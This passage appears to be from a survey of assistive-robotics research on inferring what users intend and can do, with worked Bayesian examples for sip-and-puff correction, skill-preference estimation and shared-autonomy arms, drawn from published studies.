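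The designer has to choose the distance. Sagheb and Losey warn that one that is too large can make the robot perform worse than if it copied the recorded actions. They also expect the method to fail if the people giving demonstrations have different goals, because the robot would probably settle on one goal and drop the others.

Their method treats each recorded action as the intended one plus a random error. That suits a player who sometimes misses the puck better than the coffee user, whose cup tilts every time she moves the arm. Her demonstrations are consistent, so there is little random error for the method to remove. Even if a level cup were within the chosen distance, nothing in the method would favour it over a tilted one.

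## Correcting slips on a breath-operated control

Random errors are common on a sip-and-puff device, a tube through which a person controls a wheelchair or robot arm by breathing. It is often the only control that people with severe motor impairments can use. The device measures air pressure and sorts each breath into one of four commands: a soft puff, a soft sip, a hard puff or a hard sip. Typically, a soft puff moves the robot one way and a soft sip moves it back. A robot arm can move in many directions, so the user also has to select one from a list of modes, such as up-down or left-right. A hard puff steps forwards through the list and a hard sip steps back.

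A puff that comes out slightly too hard therefore changes the mode instead of moving the robot. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, explain that slips are likely because users move the robot and switch modes by breathing through the same straw, and because breath is hard to regulate. Fatigue, stress and saliva in the straw add to the problem. A system that treated every breath as intended would infer that the user kept wanting to change mode.

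### From a measured breath to a wanted action

Gopinath and colleagues distinguish between the action the user wants, the breath she intends and the breath the device measures. She may forget which breath produces which action, an error that resembles the false beliefs of the Lunar Lander players. Or she may intend the right breath but produce a different one. Their system keeps a separate table of probabilities for each user and each kind of error.

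The researchers filled in both tables using practice tasks with known goals. For the memory table, they taught participants the controls, then showed them pictures of actions and gave them five seconds to select the matching breath. Participants repeated the training and the test until they reached a minimum standard. For the breath table, participants saw an on-screen instruction to produce a particular breath, such as a soft puff, and had five seconds to do so. They got no feedback on whether they had succeeded.

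The system combines the tables using Bayes' rule:

P(action, given the measured breath) is proportional to P(action) × the sum, over every breath she might have intended, of P(measured breath | intended breath) × P(intended breath | action)

P(action) is what the system expects the user to want at this point in the task. Suppose she is steering along a straight corridor, and the system gives a probability of 0.9 to her wanting to move forwards and 0.1 to her wanting the next mode. In calibration, she chose the right breath for each action 95% of the time and confused the two puffs otherwise. Her soft puffs registered as hard 30% of the time, and her hard puffs registered correctly 90% of the time. The device now measures a hard puff, which has four possible explanations:

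| What she wanted and intended | Calculation | Probability after the hard puff |
|---|---|---|
| To move forwards, with a soft puff that came out too hard | 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.2565 | 67% |
| To move forwards, with a hard puff chosen by mistake | 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.0405 | 11% |
| To change mode, with a hard puff | 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.0855 | 22% |
| To change mode, with a soft puff chosen by mistake that came out too hard | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0015 | Under 1% |

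The hard puff is three times as likely to be a failed soft puff as a deliberate mode change. Overall, the probability that she wanted to move forwards is 77%. If the system had started with even odds between the two actions, the probability would have been 28%, and it should have treated the hard puff as a deliberate mode change. With these tables, the system should treat a hard puff as an error only if its starting probability for forwards is at least 73%.

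The system intervenes only if its uncertainty is below a set limit and the action it infers to be most likely requires a different breath from the one it measured. Gopinath and colleagues tested two kinds of intervention. Filtered assistance blocks the command, so the robot does nothing. Corrective assistance replaces it with the command for the inferred action, so in the example the robot moves forwards.

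### Ten people following a path

Ten participants used a sip-and-puff device to guide a simulated robot along a path on a screen. The robot could move along two axes and rotate, but participants could control only one of these motions at a time, so each trial required at least five mode switches. Participants had 50 seconds to reach the goal and were told to be quick and switch modes as little as possible. Each completed 12 trials with no assistance, 12 with filtered assistance and 12 with corrective assistance, so the study had 360 trials in total.

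Corrective assistance was significantly better than no assistance on every measure of performance. With it, trials were shorter, more of them succeeded and participants reported a lower workload. Almost everyone reached the goal every time. Filtered assistance produced the longest trials, probably because it blocked the wrong command each time. There were only three modes, so participants without assistance could still reach the right one by giving the wrong command twice.

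In successful trials, both kinds of assistance cut the number of mode switches to the minimum of five, compared with up to 15 without assistance. The system enforced the best mode switches, so this result was more or less guaranteed.

Participants strongly preferred corrective assistance. They also rated filtered assistance as easier and more efficient than no assistance, even though it took longer. In his thesis, *Active Intent Disambiguation, Control Interpretation, and Arbitration for Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath (2022) calls the preference for correction "unsurprising", because there was only one best action at each point and the system immediately corrected anything else.

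The researchers set the path and the goal, so they knew what participants wanted, but they had no separate record of which breath participants intended each time. The study therefore can't show how many corrections were right. Simulated users' intentions are known, and Gopinath reports that the system's accuracy depended heavily on how well those users remembered the controls. When breath errors were rare, accuracy was 93% for users with good memories and 45% for those with the worst.

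Gopinath and colleagues show that the method can correct slips when the goal is known. They do not report whether any of the ten participants had a motor impairment, so the study does not show how well the method would work for the people who depend on the device.

### Uninjured volunteers as stand-ins

*Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020), another study from the same laboratory at Northwestern University, compared how 8 people with spinal cord injuries and 12 uninjured people controlled a real robot arm with a joystick, a set of switches around the head and a sip-and-puff device. Each person did two household tasks, such as pouring cereal or unscrewing a jar, twice with each control they could use. The injured participants completed 78 trials and the uninjured participants 144.

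| Measure | Significant difference between the groups? |
|---|---|
| How difficult people found the task | Yes, with the joystick |
| How often they gave commands | Yes, with the joystick |
| How often they switched modes | No |
| How smooth their commands were | No |
| How smoothly the arm moved | Yes |
| Variation in heart rate | Yes, with the sip-and-puff device |

The researchers also looked for signs an assistant could use to detect when someone was struggling. Frequent mode switching correlated with reported difficulty at 0.49 for uninjured people but only 0.26 for injured people. For time taken, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.29. An assistant trained on data from uninjured volunteers would therefore rely too heavily on these signs when helping an injured user.

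Nejati Javaremi and Argall concluded that data from uninjured people would not properly inform the design of assistance that adapts to its user. They thought data from both groups might be acceptable for a system that relied only on how people gave commands. But with eight injured participants, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the groups are alike. Injury may not explain all the differences they did find, because the injured group was much older (45 on average, compared with 27) and included one woman, while half of the uninjured group were women.

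Some of the difficulty seems to come from the equipment. In a pilot test, Gopinath and colleagues restricted a joystick and a set of head switches to work like a sip-and-puff device, and performance got worse and became similar across all three devices. Uninjured volunteers can reveal such problems, but they can't show how often an injured person's soft puffs come out hard, which the comparison of the two groups did not measure. They may also miss more basic obstacles. One injured participant could not use the joystick at all, and another wore a neck brace that ruled out the head switches.

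### Helping without knowing the task

The original method requires information about what the user is likely to want at each moment. This is easy to provide for a path on a screen but much harder in a kitchen, where she might reach for any of a dozen things. In *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation*, Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall (2024) replaced this information with the assumption that users never intend a collision.

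Their system predicts where each command would take the arm. If the arm would not hit a known object, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the system gives that command a probability of zero and starts with equal probabilities for the rest. It adjusts these according to the user's previous command and how long ago she gave it, then applies her personal tables. If its confidence in the result is high enough, it substitutes the inferred command, and if not, it blocks the original.

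Two people with spinal cord injuries used the system to take a cup from a shelf and put it on a table. Each made two attempts with assistance and two without:

| | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 40: collisions | 0 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Woman, 40: mode switches | 34 and 49 | 33 and 61 |
| Woman, 40: time in seconds | 119 and 167 | 124 and 149 |
| Man, 58: collisions | 5 and 6 | 0 and 0 |
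| Man, 58: mode switches | 135 and 126 | 171 and 206 |
| Man, 58: time in seconds | 455 and 528 | 350 and 351 |

The woman succeeded every time, and the man succeeded once with assistance and once without. Preventing collisions is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the system inferred the right commands, since blocking unsafe commands would also have prevented collisions. The researchers could not tell whether the extra mode switches were helpful corrections or resulted from wrong guesses. Both participants found the robot obstructive.

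The limit on uncertainty was also loose, at 0.9 on a scale where 1 means every action is equally likely. With four possible actions, the system could replace a command even when its best guess had a probability of only about one half.

Loke and Argall (2025), in *Interface-level Intent Inference for Environment-agnostic Robot Teleoperation Assistance*, removed the need to know about nearby objects as well. They trained a neural network to recognise the intended breath from patterns over time in the sip-and-puff signal. In a study with people who had spinal cord injuries, their method reduced collisions, and participants found the arm easier and more intuitive to control with it. This version depends on knowing what slips look like on the device, so it would have little basis for telling a slip from a deliberate command if both produced the same signal.

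### Overruling a deliberate command

In the corridor example, treating a hard puff as a wish to move forwards is right 77% of the time. But suppose this is one of the other 23% of cases, and the user wants to change mode, perhaps to turn and look at a noticeboard. If the system corrects her hard puff, the robot moves forwards. If she tries again and her puff comes out soft, the robot still moves forwards, so she can't get to the next mode whichever puff the device measures.

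Repeating the command does not help, because Gopinath and colleagues' method interprets each breath separately. A system that combined the breaths could use her persistence as evidence of what she wants. With these tables, a hard puff is 0.87 ÷ 0.33, or about 2.6, times as likely if she wants to change mode as if she wants to move forwards. Three in a row would turn the initial odds of 9 to 1 in favour of moving forwards into about 2 to 1 in favour of changing mode. This assumes that each slip is independent of the last. Saliva in the straw could make several puffs misregister in the same way, and the system would then mistake the repeated error for persistence.

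Filtered assistance makes a less harmful mistake here, because the robot stays still and the user can see that her command was blocked. The ten participants preferred correction, but they had all been told to follow the path, so none of them had a reason to look at a noticeboard.

The collision rule fails in a similar way. Someone may want to push a drawer shut with the robot's hand. The system gives that command a probability of zero, so it will never infer that she intends it, whatever her personal tables contain and however often she repeats it.

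Knowing how a control device works can sometimes show whether an unusual movement was deliberate. Barsoum, Nejati Javaremi and colleagues (2026) used this knowledge to clean up demonstrations in *Interface-Aware Trajectory Reconstruction of Limited Demonstrations for Robot Learning*. A joystick can move a robot arm in two directions at once, so their algorithm treats a sideways movement followed by a forward one as deliberate. A sip-and-puff device can move the arm in only one direction at a time, so the algorithm merges the two movements into a diagonal. It leaves movements unchanged near obstacles or while the robot's hand is opening or closing.

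This made sip-and-puff demonstrations 33% faster on average and their paths 24% shorter. The algorithm is given the real choice set, which the coffee-carrying robot had to guess. But a person can want what the device forces her to do, and Barsoum and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm does not yet allow for this. A user might lift a full cup straight up before moving it across, to keep hot tea away from her face. Unless the system treats her face as an obstacle, it will merge the two movements and remove her precaution. One of the researchers gave all the demonstrations, so the experiment did not test whether users would want their movements merged.

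### When calibration goes out of date

Gopinath and colleagues calibrated and tested their system in the same session, so the tables had little time to become inaccurate. Their method, like the earlier calibration methods, assumes that a person's errors stay the same, which Gopinath lists as a limitation.

Changes in either direction can cause wrong decisions. Suppose the user tires and 60% of her soft puffs now register as hard, up from 30%. The system should then treat a hard puff as an error whenever it estimates that forwards is at least 59% likely, but its old tables set the threshold at 73%, so it will leave some slips uncorrected. If her breath control improves instead, so that only 5% of soft puffs register as hard, the old tables will make the system overrule her too often. When it initially estimates that forwards is 80% likely, the old tables give a 60% probability that a hard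 puff was meant to move the robot forwards, but the correct figure is 30%.

None of these studies measured how often calibration needs repeating. The answer probably differs between someone recovering from an injury and someone whose condition is getting worse, and one tiring afternoon might affect either of them more than a month of gradual change. Calibration is also a burden. The woman who used the robot arm found the memory test confusing, which made her tables less accurate. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues concluded that calibration tasks should be closer to real use.

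Gopinath suggests updating the tables during everyday use, or estimating skill and fatigue along with the intended command. But in everyday use the system has no record of which breath the user intended. If it treats its guesses as correct, it could record deliberate commands as slips and become more likely to overrule them. Gopinath also noticed that some participants began to rely on correction once they realised the system would fix a wrong command. If the system updated its tables from their careless breaths, it would mistake carelessness for a loss of breath control. He proposes switching correction off for a while when this happens, to protect users' own skills. That would also give the system better evidence of what they can do.

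A control can also be designed so that the strength of a breath doesn't matter. *Intuitive sequence matching algorithm applied to a sip-and-puff control interface* (Schweitzer and Campeau-Lecours, 2020) describes a system in which users select a mode with a sequence of short and long breaths, somewhat like Morse code. Users can choose their own sequences and adjust how long the system waits for the next breath. Eight healthy people finished three tasks with a robot arm 30% to 42% faster than with a standard menu that scrolled through the modes automatically. The time the arm spent moving did not differ significantly, so the gain came from choosing modes faster. This design removes the need to guess what users meant, but they must control the length of a breath instead of its strength, and a user who runs out of breath during a long puff will produce a short one.

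## Estimating skill and preference at the same time

The breath-control system had to be calibrated to a user's typical errors before it could correct them. Gopinath suggested estimating skill along with the intended command, which would avoid that step. A system could keep a probability for every combination of how skilled the user might be and what she might want.

Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2023) took this approach in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations*. An earlier paper from the same team, *Incremental Estimation of Users’ Expertise Level* (Carreno-Medrano, Dahiya and colleagues, 2019), had estimated expertise alone, by measuring how far people's actions were from the best ones for a given task. The later method doesn't need to know the goal. It represents expertise by beta, the measure of reliability in noisy rationality, and infers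 beta and the reward function together. (Their paper turns the scale round, so that a low number means an expert. Here a high beta still means an expert.)

### How one record updates both estimates

The rule is the one used in Bayesian reward inference, applied to pairs:

P(beta, reward | behaviour) is proportional to P(behaviour | beta, reward) × P(beta, reward)

Suppose someone steers a robot around a warehouse and can take a narrow aisle or a wide one. The narrow aisle saves one unit of time but has one unit less clearance from the shelves. If she gives time a weight of w and clearance a weight of 1 − w, the narrow aisle scores w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1 more than the wide one. The system starts with a probability of 25% for each combination of two possible levels of expertise and two possible sets of preferences. She then takes the narrow aisle on nine trips out of ten.

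| Explanation | Chance of the narrow aisle on each trip | Probability after ten trips | Probability after five trips of another kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (beta 10), slightly favours speed (w = 0.6) | 88% | 47% | 91% |
| Expert (beta 10), strongly favours speed (w = 0.9) | Over 99% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Novice (beta 2.5), slightly favours speed (w = 0.6) | 62% | 6% | 3% |
| Novice (beta 2.5), strongly favours speed (w = 0.9) | 88% | 47% | 6% |

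The ten trips rule out some combinations but leave two tied, and a thousand more trips through the same junction would not separate them.

The last column comes from five further trips, on which two aisles are equally quick but one has an extra unit of clearance. She takes the roomier aisle every time. The expert, who cares about clearance almost as much as speed, would do so on 98% of such trips. The novice, who barely cares about clearance, would do so on 56%. Her five choices therefore favour the expert by about 16 to 1.

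This works only because the two weights must add up to one. Without a rule like this, a person who cared twice as much about everything would look the same as one who was twice as reliable.

### Two explanations for user 07

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues tested their method on simulated users and on real recordings. The recordings came from an earlier study in which eight people remotely operated a robot in a warehouse task. The researchers used one run from each of six operators. Nobody knew what these operators had wanted, so the researchers could not check the inferred preferences as they could with simulated users.

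The method found two separate explanations for user 07. Either the user was highly expert and had one set of preferences, or the user had little expertise and different preferences. This is the same kind of tie as in the table, and a single run may contain too few different choices to break it.

The two explanations call for different assistance, since a novice may need frequent help and an expert may find it a nuisance. Averaging them would describe a moderately skilled person with moderate preferences, for whom there may be no evidence. Reporting only the more likely explanation would hide the uncertainty. A system that keeps both can at least detect that it should ask the person or wait for a trip that provides clearer evidence.

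Even with perfect data, beta can't represent a steady error such as Driver B's drift to the right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* presents a method for finding the best course of action from demonstrations of mixed quality. It allows for a biased reward as well as variable actions, so it can represent steadier errors. But if a group's demonstrations are used to find one best course of action, a member who wants something else could be mistaken for someone with a bias.

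### A guide robot that stops asking

In *Online Human Capability Estimation through Reinforcement Learning and Interaction*, Sun, Cohn and Leonetti (2023) estimated specific abilities instead of general expertise. They programmed a robot to lead a person to a destination. The robot can drive fast or slowly and can ask the person to open doors that shorten the route. It learns by trial and error, gaining 50 points for arriving and losing one for each step and 50 whenever it gets too far ahead of the person.

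If the person walks slowly, such a robot would eventually learn not to drive fast, but it would have to learn this separately in each part of the building. Sun and colleagues therefore added an estimate of what the person can do. The designers list the abilities that each of the robot's actions requires, and the robot disables an action everywhere once the person seems too unlikely to have one of those abilities.

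The evidence is unusual, because it consists of the robot's own behaviour. Before meeting anyone, the robot trains in simulation with people who have every combination of abilities, so it has a good policy for each. It then compares what it has learned to do with a new person against those policies:

P(abilities | actions) is proportional to P(abilities) × the product, over the robot's actions, of P(action | situation, abilities)

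Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.8 that a man can open doors. At a closed door, it takes the long way round 30% of the time under its policy for people who can open doors, and 90% of the time under its policy for people who can't. After some unsuccessful requests, the robot has learned to take the long way round. The first detour lowers the probability to (0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.57, and the second lowers it to 0.31. If the limit is 0.5, the robot then stops asking him to open any door.

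In the simulated building, robots that estimated abilities adapted faster than robots that relied on trial and error alone. Sun and colleagues also simulated a sorting task in which the person might be unable to tell red from orange or to swap two objects. They then tested a real robot in a scavenger hunt through six rooms, where it estimated whether its human partner could walk fast, see distant objects, tell red from orange and locate a sound. They showed results for three of the 16 combinations of abilities, averaged over five trials each. The estimates fluctuated but eventually became correct in every case, after up to several hundred actions. Sun and colleagues do not say whether the partners really had these limits or acted them out.

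### Refusals that look like inability

In the simulated building, a person who can open doors still refuses 5% of the time. Sun and colleagues added these refusals to make the simulation more realistic, and the robot handled them. They do not report a test with someone who can open doors but always refuses. The design implies that the robot would conclude that this person can't open doors, because constant refusal would produce the same delays and detours as inability.

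The 5% figure makes persistent refusal look almost impossible. If refusals are independent, a capable person refuses all three requests in only one of every 8,000 sets of three. If an observer took the figure literally and was initially 80% confident that the man could open doors, a single refusal would lower that confidence to 17%.

Adding "can, but won't" to the list of explanations would prevent false certainty. Suppose the observer starts with 80% for "able and usually willing", 10% for "unable" and 10% for "able but always refuses". One refusal changes these to about 17%, 42% and 42%. Further refusals nearly rule out the first explanation but leave the other two equally likely.

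The mistake is harmless when the robot is choosing a route, because it should stop asking in either case. But it matters if the same estimate guides other decisions. A robot that had recorded "cannot open doors" might open one for him and lead him into a room he had been trying to avoid. In the scavenger hunt, the robot could reject its partner's answer about whether an object was in the room and search for itself. That is sensible if the partner can't see the object, but a robot that had wrongly classed its partner as unable would also stop taking his word.

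The error could also sustain itself. If the robot never asks again, it takes the long way round at every door. The update would count these detours as further evidence of inability, even though they happen only because the robot has disabled the request. This too is an inference from the design. Occasionally asking again would help if the person had changed his mind or recovered his strength.

### Carrying an estimate from one task to the next

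Sun and colleagues' robot has to learn again for each task. In a later paper from Leonetti's group, *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate abilities that stay the same across tasks. They note that a person who leaves a bulky object for the robot or avoids part of a home may be following a strategy, or may be unable to do that part of the work.

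Their method must be given the goal of each task. After a task, it draws several hundred possible sets of abilities, computes how the robot and a person with each set would have divided the work, and keeps the sets whose plans resemble what happened. In a simulated flat with 20 possible abilities, such as picking things up in the kitchen or putting them down in the bedroom, the estimates were almost entirely correct after five tasks. But the robot had also been given the simulated person's preferences. These included how much effort every action took, and that the person found plates and bowls easier to handle than the robot did.

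Inferring abilities was harder with real people. Fifteen people each played 15 rounds of a cooking game in which the researchers had disabled some of their actions, such as handling vegetables. People often departed from the single plan the method predicted, so it rejected nearly all the candidates, including correct ones. An improved version compared each person's actions with up to 50 varied plans. For the three kinds of restriction, this reduced the share of abilities it got wrong from 49% to 29%, from 75% to 39%, and from 46% to 27%.

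For two of the three kinds of restriction, the improved method did only slightly better than a robot that assumed players could do everything. Each of these restrictions removed three of the ten abilities, so that robot would have been wrong about 30% of them, while the improved method was wrong about 29% and 27%. Tisnikar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model preferences, so it can't systematically predict which of several feasible strategies a person will choose. They propose estimating abilities and preferences together in future work.

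### People who are still learning

The methods so far assume that a person's preferences and abilities stay fixed while the system observes them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that how a person learns affects what an observer can find out about her. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that a learner can sometimes reveal more than someone who has finished learning.

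In the simplest example, a person presses one of two buttons and gets an apple or a banana. Suppose each button is equally likely to give either fruit. Someone who knows this has no reason to favour a button, so an observer can't infer her tastes from her presses. A beginner who gets an apple on her first press doesn't know that it was luck. She will tend to press the same button again if she prefers apples and switch if she prefers bananas.

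Giles and Chan then simulated people with one of four reward functions that differed only by shaping terms. Experienced people behaved identically under all four, so the system learned nothing about which was correct. When the simulated person was a fairly reliable learner, over 500 demonstrations the probability of the correct function approached 1. On a small grid, however, very reliable people revealed more after they had finished learning than while they were still learning.

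The system also has to account for whether the person is still learning. On the same grid, where each of 25 reward functions started with a probability of 4%, a system that treated a learner as experienced raised the correct function's probability only slightly above 4% after 181 demonstrations. Treating an experienced person as a learner was about as bad. A system that allowed for learning but had the wrong setting for how the person learned usually still did much better than one that ignored learning.

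All of this was in simulation, and it does not show why a learner improved. The simulated learners keep one estimated value for each action in each situation. That value rises if a driver discovers that the left-hand corridor is pleasant or that she can reach it. To explain why she turned left more often, an observer would need to know whether she had been unsure that she would like the corridor or that she could reach it.

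Another approach, in *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (Schrum, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), treats skill as whatever persists across a person's attempts, as opposed to the effects of tiredness or risk-taking on one attempt. The model gives each person a single description of their skill and predicts their behaviour as a blend of typical novice and expert behaviour. It outperformed the comparison methods in motor racing and baseball, and improved predictions of an instructor's feedback by 10%.

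Behavior that persists is more likely to reflect someone's skill than a bad day, but it could also reflect a preference, since preferences persist too. Schrum and colleagues try to keep personal style out of the estimate by comparing people only with novices and experts, but one of the novice patterns they mention is being overcautious. Slow driving is good evidence of low skill on a racetrack, where everyone wants a fast lap. But a wheelchair driver may not want to go faster, and a model built this way could score her caution as low skill.

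### Watching a partner's partner

*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a case with physical limits and no conflicting preferences. A helper robot watches two other robots carry an object together. One of them has a hidden limit, such as a joint that can't move quickly. The helper then replaces the limited robot's partner in a new task, carrying an object past obstacles, while the limit stays the same.

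The method scores each possible limit by how well it predicts the actions of both robots. The unrestricted robot's actions are useful because that robot compensates for its partner's limit. With eight demonstrations, ignoring the unrestricted robot raised the error for arms on fixed bases from 0.019 to 0.043, where 0 means the estimate is entirely correct.

| | Rod in two dimensions | Two arms on fixed bases | Two arms on mobile bases |
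|---|---|---|---|
| Possible limits considered | 2,665 | 172 | 475 |
| Error with Tisnikar and colleagues' method | 0.302 | 0.074 | 0.250 |
| Error with the new method | 0.002 | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| Success on new tasks, ignoring limits | 52% | 0% | 26% |
| Success on new tasks, with inferred limits | 93% | 85% | 63% |
| Success on new tasks, with the true limits | 96% | 89% | 70% |

Inferring the limits was therefore nearly as useful as being told them. But the experiments were all simulated, with three hidden limits per setting. Ye and colleagues assumed that the helper knew the goal, the physics, the full list of possible limits and how the robots choose their actions. They generated the demonstrations with the same model of behaviour that the method used to interpret them. Both robots' only goal was to deliver the object, so a robot that never moved in some direction was either unable to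 or did not need to.

Human companions also compensate, but for more than one reason. A man who always takes the heavy end of the table may know that his wife can't lift it, or he may just be polite.

### Changes between tasks that help

Repeating the same task does little to separate skill from preference. Changing the trade-offs a person faces can separate random errors from weak preferences, as with the second pair of aisles, but it won't reveal a steady drift like Driver B's.

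Changing the goal helps separate inability from preference if the person adopts the new goal and her abilities stay the same. In Lee and colleagues' shopping experiment, the list changed every round, while the robot carried over its estimate of what the participant could pick up. A participant who leaves an item on the shelf in one round may not need it, but if she leaves it in every round, even though different lists call for it, she probably can't pick it up. A failed attempt was evidence both that she wanted the item and that she couldn't get it.

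This reasoning fails when a person has the same dislike in every task. Suppose a woman shares the housework with a robot and never carries anything into the bedroom, whatever the day's goal. She may be unable to get through the narrow door, or she may dislike the room. If the robot can always do the bedroom jobs, both explanations predict the same division of labour in every task.

Inability and dislike lead to different behavior when the robot is unavailable and the job matters enough. Suppose having a blanket on the bed is worth 10 points to the woman, and going into the room she dislikes takes away 6. Without the robot, she gains 4 points by taking the blanket in herself, so she probably will, whereas a woman who can't get through the door will not. If going in takes away 12 points, she will leave the blanket where it is, just as if she were unable to move it. The test can therefore tell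 mild reluctance from inability, but a firm refusal looks the same as inability. It also requires the robot to withhold help from someone who may need it.

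## Robot arms that help before the goal is certain

A person steering a robot arm towards a glass of water needs help within seconds, so the system can't watch her across several tasks first. It has only her last few joystick movements to go on. This is the usual situation in shared autonomy, which divides control of a machine between a person's commands and the machine's own actions. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* gives a common rule for combining the two:

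movement = (1 − α) × the person's command + α × the robot's command

The person has full control when α is 0, and the robot has full control when α is 1. Many systems give little or no help until they are confident about the goal, which can take most of the task. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) found that when people used a system of this kind to pick up food, it helped only 31% of the time. It took 29 seconds on average to become confident enough to start helping.

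Their alternative starts helping while several goals are still likely. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell had introduced it in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), which applied an older planning method to shared autonomy.

### From joystick movements to likely goals

The robot assumes that the person is noisily rational, so the more an input adds to the cost of reaching her goal, the less likely she is to make it. It then applies Bayes' rule:

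P(goal, given the inputs) is proportional to P(goal) × the product, over all inputs so far, of P(input | arm's position, goal)

Suppose a woman has a cup to her left, a phone straight ahead and a remote control to her right. She can push the joystick left, ahead or right. If a push costs nothing extra when it points at the object she wants, 1 when it is one direction off and 2 when it is two directions off, then with a beta of 1 the probabilities are:

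| What she wants | Push left | Push ahead | Push right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Phone | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Remote control | 9% | 24% | 67% |

If the three objects start out equally likely, one push ahead raises the probability that the phone is the goal to 54% and lowers the other two probabilities to 23% each. A push to the left then changes the probabilities to 53% for the cup, 40% for the phone and 7% for the remote control.

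Javdani and colleagues used a simple cost function for real arms, in which every moment far from the object has the same cost and moments close to it have a lower one. When the hand is far away, the objects the user is making progress towards therefore become more likely. If the user keeps the hand close to one object, that object becomes more likely even without further progress.

Only the person's own inputs count as evidence. If the robot also counted the arm's movement, it would move towards the cup because the cup seemed likely, and then treat that movement as further evidence for the cup.

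### Moving towards several objects at once

Hindsight optimisation compares possible movements by their average remaining cost across the goals, weighted by each goal's probability. It calculates each cost as if the robot were about to learn the true goal.

In the example, suppose the cup and the remote control lie 37 degrees to either side of the phone, which is straight ahead, and that moving directly towards an object for a second brings the arm one second closer to it. If the cup has a 53% chance of being the goal, a second of movement towards it saves 0.87 seconds on average. Moving towards the phone saves slightly more, 0.88 seconds, even though the phone is less likely to be the goal, because it also brings the arm closer to the other two objects. The best direction is about 17 degrees to the left, which saves 0.92 seconds.

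The benefit is larger when every goal requires the same awkward step. To spear any piece of food, for example, the arm has to point the fork downwards. But if the hand is midway between two equally likely objects, no movement brings it closer to both.

An exact solution would also account for what the robot could learn later, but that takes too much computation for an arm that moves continuously. The approximation is fast enough to update the robot's help 50 times a second, but the robot never acts just to find out what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because the person constantly gives input, and because earlier work suggests that people get frustrated when a system treats them as a source of answers.

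### A push the user cannot make

This defence assumes that the person's inputs can show what she wants. Suppose the woman wants the cup but cannot push the joystick to the left, so her best available push is straight ahead. After five of these pushes, a robot that assumes she can push in all three directions will give the phone a probability of 97% and the cup about 1%.

A robot that knew her true choice set would do better. If she can push only ahead or right, someone who wants the cup and someone who wants the phone would both push ahead 73% of the time. After five pushes ahead, the cup and the phone would each have a probability of just under 50%. The robot could then move towards both for a while, but more pushes would never make one more likely than the other. It would have to ask her which she wants, which a robot using hindsight optimisation never does.

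Weak pushes on the control cause a milder problem. They move the arm less, so each one is weaker evidence for any goal. If a user can push with only a tenth of the usual strength, the robot needs roughly ten times as many pushes to become equally confident, which delays help for the people who may need it most. Slips on the control would add more error.

Letting go of the joystick doesn't change the probabilities in this system, and the arm keeps moving towards whatever position is best on average. That suits someone whose hand is tired, but not someone who let go because she had changed her mind.

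### Faster help that people did not prefer

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell tested hindsight optimisation with ten people who had robotics experience but had not used the system before. Each person used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with hindsight optimisation and once with a system that waited until it was confident of the person's goal before blending its commands with theirs.

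People were significantly faster with hindsight optimisation than with blending (p = 0.006) and used the joysticks less (p = 0.021). They recognised that they were faster, but they felt less in control, and one participant disliked the feeling that the robot had "a mind of its own". Participants leaned towards blending, with an average preference of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation). This preference was not statistically significant, but it surprised the researchers, who had expected people to give up some control for speed.

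The researchers contrast this with Kim and colleagues' 2012 study of people with spinal cord injuries who used an assistive robot. Those users also preferred more control, but unlike in the grasping study, keeping it did not measurably lengthen their completion times.

Javdani and colleagues later ran a harder test with 23 able-bodied people aged 19 to 59, and analysed the results of 22. Participants used a joystick to position a fork above one of three pieces of food. They tried each of four methods five times: direct control, blending, hindsight optimisation and full autonomy. The robot chose the food itself under full autonomy, but with the other three methods participants named the piece they wanted before each trial, so the researchers knew the goal.

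| Measure | Hindsight optimisation compared with direct control | Compared with blending | Compared with full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Speed | Faster | Faster | Slower |
| Feeling of control | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Rank in order of preference | No significant difference | Higher | No significant difference |

This time people preferred hindsight optimisation to blending, probably because it helped them turn the fork, which was the hard part. The blending system typically became confident only after people had turned the fork themselves. Full autonomy was the fastest method, but people on average ranked direct control above it, although the difference wasn't significant. So speed matters to people, but these results don't support a rule that they want whatever finishes the task fastest.

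The camera sometimes misjudged slightly where the food was. When participants tried to correct the fork's position, the hindsight system kept moving it back, even though it had identified the piece of food they wanted.

### Wanting control or struggling with the help

A person who turns down a robot's help may want to do the task herself, or she may find the help hard to use.

The grasping study has evidence for both explanations. Participants rated separately how much they felt in control and whether the robot did what they wanted. The two systems differed more on feeling in control, which suggests that some people missed being in control even when the robot moved as they wished. The researchers also calculated how the robot would have moved if it had known the right object from the start. One participant who preferred blending had sometimes pushed against even those movements. That person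 apparently objected to how the robot did the task, and a perfect guess about the goal would not have removed the objection.

Other participants seemed to need practice. One disliked hindsight optimisation at first but came to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved. With only three recorded grasps per system, the study could not show how many others would have changed their minds with more practice.

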